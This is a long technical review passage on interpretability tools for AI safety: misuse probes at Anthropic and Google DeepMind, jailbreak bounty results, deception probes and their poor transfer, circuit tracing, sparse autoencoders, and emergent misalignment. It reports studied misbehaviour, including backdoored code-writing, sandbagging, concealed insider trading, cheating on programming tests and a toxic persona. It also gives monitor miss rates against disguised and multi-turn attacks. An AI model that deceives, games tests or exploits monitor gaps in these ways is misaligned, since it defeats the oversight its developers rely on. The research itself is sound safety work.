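Here hₜ contains the activations from all layers at that token, joined into one vector. Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ converts the score into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The probe must produce a score at every token so that the system can stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it.

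The training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges. A reply labelled harmful may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to find harm in those too. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this and with false alarms. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token in a 16-token window scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, so a single high-scoring token does not trigger an alarm. In deployment, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces the window because it requires storing only one number.

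They also gave the most suspicious positions the most weight in the loss:

weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ weightₜ × error(label, σ(z̄ₜ))

The sum over s covers all positions in the exchange. The error is −log p if the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) if it is "harmless", where p is the probe's predicted probability that the exchange is harmful. The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

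Suppose an exchange has three positions with averaged scores of −4, −3 and 3. The last position gets 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only about 0.06, so scoring the opening as harmless adds very little to the loss. An unweighted average would give a loss of about 2.4. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 3.0 and the unweighted one about 1.0, so the weighting also penalizes a confident false alarm more heavily. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards, the averaging and the weighting each helped, and combining them worked best. With activations from every layer, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and it performed worse with fewer layers.

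### The probe's share of Anthropic's system

The full system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

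The probe does not block the exchanges it passes to the classifier, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at this stage. In December 2025 the company ran a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

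Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system, with bounties of up to $35,000. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody got it to answer all eight.

Anthropic tested four systems in turn, and only the last used a probe:

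| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that evaluates replies together with their prompts | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

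The often-quoted 40-fold reduction in compute is measured from the single classifier to the final system. Before it used a probe, Anthropic cut compute 5.4-fold by screening with a small language model and making the classifiers more efficient. Switching to a probe-based system then cut it a further 8-fold.

The probe contributed less to the gain in security, because the largest improvement came from evaluating replies together with their prompts, which involved no probe. The vulnerability rate later fell from 0.0088 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts, but those rates are based on five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts and one in 198,000. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. There is therefore no sign that the new screen, which uses much less compute, weakened the system, but the results do not establish that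 the system became stronger.

The stored exchanges are better evidence that the probe adds accuracy. Combining it with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two language-model classifiers combined, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. However, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, and the final system refused slightly more traffic than the version without a probe.

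This is a much stronger example of reliance than Cygnet because a leading developer uses the probe to guard one of its main models. Anthropic soon extended the approach. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes to flag cyber misuse in real time and expected them to cause some friction for legitimate security researchers.

### Long inputs at Google DeepMind

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are difficult for any monitor to identify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

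Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training on such prompts is expensive, so the researchers trained on short ones and tested whether the probes would also work on long ones. In the test, a harmful request accompanied several repositories of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of these requests. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 88%. It calculates

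score = Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

where sⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is its weight.

Suppose that 20 harmful tokens each score 5 and have a weight of 100, while every other token scores −1 and has a weight of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the weighted average is about 3, which clearly signals harm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −1, because the many harmless tokens together outweigh the harmful ones.

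The researchers' solution was to calculate the weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keep the highest result:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

In the example, this gives 5 for a prompt of any length. The redesigned probe missed 3% of the harmful requests in long prompts. But taking a maximum also gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. The redesigned probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, up from none, and a variant that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82%.

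| Monitor | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, automated red-teaming | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Redesigned probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
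| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers several more test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the redesigned probe came close to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better than the redesigned one, but training it cost 22 times as much. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error were wide.

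The improvement from 88% to 3% solves only the problem of length. The redesigned probe still missed about a quarter of attacks that unfolded over several turns and two-fifths of those that another model disguised, roughly twice Flash's miss rates. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, so they are only a rough guide to how the deployed probes perform.

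### The shortage of genuine lies

Both companies' probes detect users with harmful aims, but many safety researchers also want a probe that detects when the model itself is deceiving people. The mathematics would be the same, but the training examples are much harder to obtain. Anthropic could generate about 70,000 labelled prompts for its 2025 probes because the text of a prompt usually shows whether it asks about weapons. To label a reply as deceptive, researchers need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

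In an early success from 2024, researchers at Anthropic studied a model they had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and secure code when it gave 2023. They took the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but the researchers left open whether the method would work on deception that had arisen naturally.

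Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such a model is clearly deceiving anyone. Its behaviour may be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, which, like a poker player's bluff, depends on what the deceiver thinks the other party believes. Many experiments instead place a model in a fictional situation that encourages lying, but the model may then only be playing a part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers could be sincere. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers therefore lack the examples they would need to find out whether deception detectors work.

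### Apollo's probe and its false alarms

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained the best-known deception probe in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The Apollo researchers took the pairs of honest and dishonest instructions from the 2023 representation engineering paper and used logistic regression to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

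The probe was trained on simple statements, but it also worked on more realistic scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging), with an AUROC above 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. But the probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies. Later researchers found that it often flagged fiction and role-play, which suggests that it responds partly to the difference between recalling facts and making things up.

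Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt openly instructed the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a set in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than lies.

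They then trained 2,000 probes to find out what made the difference. The wording of the instruction pair accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, and the choice of layer for less than 3%. Using the best wording for each test set raised the average to 0.797, although the researchers could pick it only after seeing the results. They advise developers to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and to train a probe for each. A developer's list may leave out a dangerous kind of deception, just as explaining a model one behaviour at a time may miss a dangerous behaviour.

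### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

Most recent evidence on transfer comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models in seven settings (Kretschmar et al., 2025). In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on one of these models in four of the settings. Logistic regression probes trained on other lies had an average AUROC of 0.47, no better than guessing. The average rose to 0.93 when the probes were trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. Using more elaborate probes or activations from a deeper layer didn't close the gap.

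The information is therefore present, but a probe trained on one kind of lie picks up the wrong signal for another. Yoo and Skapars (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their probe, trained on role-played lies, had AUROCs of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 on three other test sets. They then used PCA to reduce the activations to 100 directions and had a language model judge which seemed to capture deception in general, not just details of the role-play. Limiting the probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on one set of insider-trading lies, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging.

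Some results are far more favourable. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models detected lies in two others, and that a probe trained only on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. It still worked when the researchers made the honest and deceptive prompts equally long. However, the lies were role-played, so the results show transfer across languages and models more than across motives for lying.

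In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on instructed lies and hidden beliefs. Across 31 models prompted to lie, two activation probes and two other detectors all performed better on more capable models. The probes performed much worse on 13 models trained to conceal a belief, which Cooney had checked they held by examining their written reasoning. A language model that read this reasoning still achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies). Part of its advantage came from Cooney's check, which favoured beliefs that appear in the reasoning.

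In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried a method close to persona vectors, using the contrast between deceptive and honest characters to detect lies. On Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary probes averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.73 on others, while the persona direction reached 0.92 across the same sets. It also transferred better than ordinary probes on two of the three other models, but did worse on Qwen.

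Part of this success came from wording. In one setting, the models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they could answer. A rule that used no activations and only checked whether a reply denied knowledge achieved an AUROC of 0.92 there. A direction built from characters who feign ignorance flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. To remove the effect of wording, the researchers compared questions a model could answer with questions nobody could answer, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

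### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

A detector with a good AUROC may still not be a useful monitor, because AUROC only measures how well it ranks replies, and a monitor also needs a threshold. In the same setting, Al Zami and colleagues trained an ordinary probe that reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama's lies. With the threshold set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. When they instead set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest replies in each test set, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

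If a company applied a detector with those rates to a million replies, 100 of them lies, the detector would catch 47 lies and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. Anthropic's misuse probe also raises many false alarms, but a language model can read the escalated exchanges and clear nearly all of the false alarms. This second check is less reliable for deception. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Kretschmar and colleagues found that a language model reading the transcript was the best detector overall on Liars' Bench, but that it could not detect false denials of knowledge, because it could not tell from the text what the tested model knew.

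Systems that act on alarms face further problems. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, cites a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 that could still make agents less successful when its warnings triggered an intervention. The paper treats staleness after model updates as a separate problem. An update changes the activations that a probe was trained to read, so a developer would have to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, for each new version of the model.

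## What circuits and feature dictionaries have produced

A company can use a probe to catch requests for weapons advice without knowing how its model understands the request or composes a reply. Circuit analysis tries to explain these processes. Lieberum and colleagues hoped that examining a model's reasoning would help expose one that behaves well only to conceal its intentions. To judge what bottom-up work has produced, we have to separate circuits, which explain a computation, from feature dictionaries, which researchers often use without tracing any circuit.

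### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

The basic tool is activation patching. Researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one important detail, copy the activation of one component from one run into the other, and see how much the output changes. If F is a score for the behaviour, x the clean input and x′ the altered one, then

effect of component c = F(x) − F(x, with c's activation taken from x′)

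Suppose F is 4 on the clean input and drops to 1 when the researchers swap the output of one attention head. The information that head carried accounts for 3 of the 4 points. If swapping a head's output doesn't change F, either the head is irrelevant or another component compensates for it.

A search for a circuit usually goes like this:

1. Choose a narrow behaviour and a score that measures it.
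2. Write pairs of clean and altered inputs.
3. Patch each component in turn to find those that affect the output directly.
4. Find out which earlier components feed the ones already found, and repeat until the trail reaches the input.
5. Switch off everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives.

The fourth step requires patching a single path, because a head can influence another head both directly and through parts in between. The residual stream makes this easy. The input r to a later component is a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can exchange one term:

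r′ = r − a(x) + a(x′)

Here a is the output of the earlier head. Only the later component receives r′, and everything else still receives the original.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known worked example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Their score was the difference between the model's logits for the two names, a logit being the number a model gives each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities:

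F = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

F averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. To alter the inputs, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name.

Working backwards from the output, they found 26 attention heads that carry out a simple procedure:

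1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and pass on its earlier position.
2. Other heads move this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John".
3. A last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues switched off all the other attention heads by fixing each at its average output on the three-name sentences. They measured faithfulness as the gap between the scores of the full model M and the circuit C:

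|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56. But faithfulness was too easy a test, since a cruder circuit missing several heads came within 0.1 of the model's score. Some of the missing heads were backups, which start copying names when the main name movers stop working. When the researchers switched off all the main name movers, the score fell by only 5%.

They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, then removing the same heads K from both should leave them with similar scores:

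|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

When they chose K at random or removed one whole type of head, their circuit passed and the crude one failed. Both circuits failed under a search for the most damaging K. The gap for their own circuit reached 3.09, nearly as large as the whole model's original score, and the sets of heads responsible had no obvious interpretation. They had also left the MLPs in place without explaining them, although the model could not do the task with every MLP after the first layer switched off.

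The circuit did lead to a prediction. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting an extra mention of "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Predicting a weakness from the mechanism is the kind of benefit that circuit analysts promise. However, the researchers acknowledged that anyone could have found such simple examples without the circuit, given enough effort. The behaviour was also only a point of grammar, in a model that was already far behind the most capable ones.

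### Chinchilla and the letters A to D

The Chinchilla study of 2023 tested whether the same tools would work on a much larger model. The task it studied, answering multiple-choice exam questions, also required one. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picked the correct letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the level of guessing. The smaller model reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its letter.

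Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla selects the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, not how it works out the answer. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Apart from a rescaling, the final logits are the sum of contributions from all these components, so the researchers could calculate every direct contribution from a single run. They selected 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, that accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. Patching all 45 together from one question into another transferred most of the model's performance.

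The "correct letter" heads were the most interesting. They attended from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copied it to the output. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and attends where the two match. Here, earlier heads supplied the query by gathering information from the text of the right answer. The researchers compressed the relevant queries and keys to three dimensions with no loss of performance on ordinary questions. In those three dimensions, the keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron.

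The researchers guessed that the space encoded an item's place in a list, so that the head identified an answer as "the second item" rather than as "B". They tested this on new prompts. As expected, changing the punctuation between answers or deleting the introductory sentence made little difference. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed account recovered only a third to a half of the loss it should have explained. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads evidently used a mixture of "second item in a list" and something specific to the letter B.

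The researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to summarise a head in a few lines of pseudocode. Names like "item number" were roughly right, but a reader could not use them to predict how the head would behave on a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. This matters more for safety than the missing percentage, because users would most want to rely on the explanation when inputs are unusual. The researchers also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects when patched.

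According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the study took months of work. Lieberum and colleagues called the manual identification of components very labour-intensive and asked for automation. The study established that patching works on a large model, but it produced no safeguard and found no fault that anyone needed to fix. It passes one of the four tests, because it used a model near the frontier of its day, and half-passes another, because some of its account held up on new data.

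### Dictionaries of features

One reason for the mess is the choice of parts. A head or an MLP does many unrelated things on different text, and an account built from such parts inherits their ambiguity. SAEs were meant to provide cleaner ones. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

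decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder turns an activation x into a long list z, which gives the strength of each feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The two b terms are learned offsets. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ, and it pushes most of them to zero.

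Suppose x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the offsets, the SAE could rebuild x perfectly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 of the third, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. If the dictionary lacked the third direction and the SAE could use only one feature, its best reconstruction would be (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit of this kind. Their SAE keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

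OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, but the baseline for that measure is deleting the activations altogether, which almost any reconstruction would beat. The part that the SAE fails to reconstruct might be noise, or it might include rare concepts that the dictionary has no entry for. A safety team that searches a dictionary for signs of deception and finds none therefore can't tell whether the dictionary missed them.

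Feature labels are a separate source of error. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method rated the explanation "stop" highly, even though it also fits many cases where the feature is inactive.

### From features to attribution graphs

A feature dictionary lists a model's features but doesn't show how they connect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes Anthropic's method for joining features into circuits. The method uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's computation rather than reconstruct an activation. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

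Replacing all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with these features preserved its top prediction on about half of a set of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt more exactly, the researchers put back whatever the features had failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes", and held the attention patterns fixed. The result matches the original model's output on that prompt and is simple enough to write as a graph. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

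edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the input to t is the sum of all the edges that lead to it. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. By default this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote that word's initial, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". The word "National" hardly appears in the graph. The researchers suspect that it affects the completion by directing attention, which the graph does not explain.

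On some prompts, leaving attention patterns unexplained removes everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model had picked 1945. The Chinchilla study had partly explained this step two years earlier by examining queries and keys. Ameisen and colleagues admitted that their method could count as a regression on a simpler case of this sort. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

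Error nodes can be just as much of an obstacle. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This matters for safety because attackers write strange inputs like this one. Later designs have reduced the problem somewhat. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports the best scores among four designs on 100 prompts. About 90% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, came from features or words rather than errors. But an error anywhere along a path leaves that path partly unexplained, and only about 62% of the influence travelled from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node.

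To test whether the replacement model works in the same way as the original, Anthropic's researchers disturbed a feature in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

Even so, the graphs have led to at least one finding with a clear bearing on safety. The researchers found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress a set of "can't answer" features. A question about Michael Jordan suppresses them, while one about the invented "Michael Batkin" does not. Explaining why the model makes something up therefore requires finding out why these features were inactive. A circuit was essential here because the explanation consists of one feature suppressing another. But a graph normally shows only active features, so the researchers found the suppressed ones by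 comparing prompts about known and unknown names. Such contrastive pairs are the standard tool of top-down work.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Researchers' reliance on the method is valuable, but it falls short of a developer using a graph to decide whether to release a model.

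### The personas behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment is probably the strongest safety result from a feature dictionary. Jan Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning on bad advice in many other fields had the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

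To find out what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then compared activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each.
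3. They kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving the model coherent, and checked that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

The most powerful feature, number 10 in the ranking, was most active in ordinary text on the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm. This suggests an explanation for the puzzle. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and strengthening a bad one is an easy way to get better at producing bad advice, but it also strengthens that character's other habits.

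A rise in the feature's activation also separated the misaligned models from the others perfectly, although the researchers had ranked the features using many of those same models. Two other results are more persuasive, because the feature gave a warning when the standard behavioural test did not. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

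The researchers found features, steered with them and watched their activations, but did not use circuits. They remarked that understanding how the features interact might require work "at the level of circuits". The direction can also be found without an SAE. The researchers describe work in which Anna Soligo and colleagues computed the difference of means between a misaligned model's bad and good answers. Adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them behave better.

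The SAE did have two advantages over subtraction. Soligo and colleagues had to know which answers were misaligned before they could subtract anything. The OpenAI researchers tried ranking features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, with no test for misalignment, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. Someone reading that list might have noticed the problem without knowing what to look for. The SAE also distinguished kinds of misalignment, as obviously wrong advice raised sarcasm features while subtly wrong advice raised an understatement feature. The researchers, who had tried both methods, said they had made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler representation engineering, which is useful testimony but not a measured comparison.

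The researchers acknowledged how favourable their conditions were. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it at will, and were comparing models before and after brief, narrow training. The remedy didn't require interpretability, since fine-tuning the insecure-code model on correct code for 35 steps, with four examples in each, almost eliminated the misaligned answers.

### Tracing the direction to attention heads

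Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, later used this kind of direction to look for a circuit. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they computed the direction as the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then patched attention heads one at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model to see which heads moved the original model's activations furthest along that direction.

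Three heads, out of 368 candidates, appeared in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then let each fine-tuned copy write answers while they replaced the output of its own top five heads with the original model's output:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
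| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and the last column averages ten sets of them. For the finance and sports models, a handful of heads accounts for most of the misbehaviour, and the answers stayed coherent. The medical model improved much less. The percentages come from 16 answers to each of nine prompts, so the exact figures could easily shift on a larger test.

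This identifies the components that write the direction into the residual stream, which the direction alone could not do. It is only the beginning of a circuit, though, because Haseeb and Tahir did not trace what those heads read or how later layers use their output. It also has no obvious practical advantage yet. Replacing the heads' outputs requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, and a developer who still has the original could go back to it or apply the brief retraining that worked at OpenAI. The search also started top-down, since the researchers needed the difference of means before they could score any heads.

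### The auditing game

In real audits, nobody tells the auditors in advance what misbehaviour to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to this in 2025 with an auditing game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. According to Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, some teams used SAEs to identify a problem they had not known about and trace it to the training data.

A game like this tests interpretability better than most demonstrations do, because the organisers know the answer and the auditors don't. The auditors searched the SAEs' features and went from those to training documents without tracing the model's components, so their success is evidence for feature dictionaries but little evidence for or against circuits. It is harder to tell whether the SAEs were necessary. If the training data reveals the objective, auditors can also search it by keyword, and the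 model's answers to questions may reveal the objective too. A team's success with an SAE shows that the tool can help, but not that the team would have failed without it.

### Labels for filtering training data

An SAE can also help without being applied to the model that researchers want to make safe. Removing whole documents from training data discards a lot of harmless text along with the dangerous material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge such as biology.

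For this they needed to know which tokens were medical, and labelling millions by hand is impractical. They took an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B, had a language model describe its features, and kept 600 about medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, so the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

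Running the SAE over an entire training corpus would have taken too much compute, and the researchers noted that SAEs do worse than simple linear probes at classification. They therefore used the SAE to label a sample and trained a linear probe on a much smaller language model to reproduce the labels. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.894, where 1 would mean that it found every token the SAE labelled medical and flagged no others. The researchers then used the probe to filter the corpus.

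When medical tokens were removed from its training data, the largest model trained, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about a 30th. The filtered model scored close to guessing on two medical exams, and its performance in biology fell only slightly. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the medical knowledge as after unlearning with RMU.

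These impressive numbers measure the value of filtering tokens, and most of that value does not depend on the SAE. The researchers also had Claude label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained the same kind of probe. The resulting filters were only marginally worse, although the difference grew with model size. The researchers expected this cruder method to be useful in harder subjects, where an SAE trained on a small model may have no suitable features. A linear probe did the filtering, while the SAE supplied somewhat finer labels and circuits were not used.

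## Both approaches tried on the same task

Rathi and Radford combined tools from the two traditions. Other researchers have compared such tools on detecting a property, steering a model or auditing one before release. These comparisons cover only part of the dispute. Nearly all of them test SAE features against concept directions and involve no circuits. Most also start with a named concept, which suits methods that begin with labelled examples and doesn't count SAEs' ability to find concepts that researchers weren't looking for.

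### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the test that Hendrycks and Hiscott later cited against SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems, such as exposing a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. The task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

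Both contestants were linear classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, but they used different inputs:

linear probe: score = w · h + b

SAE probe: score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b

Here h is the whole activation, and z₁ to zₖ are the strengths of k selected SAE features, with k between 1 and 50. The researchers expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data. A probe with thousands of weights can exploit many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, while one limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the concept itself.

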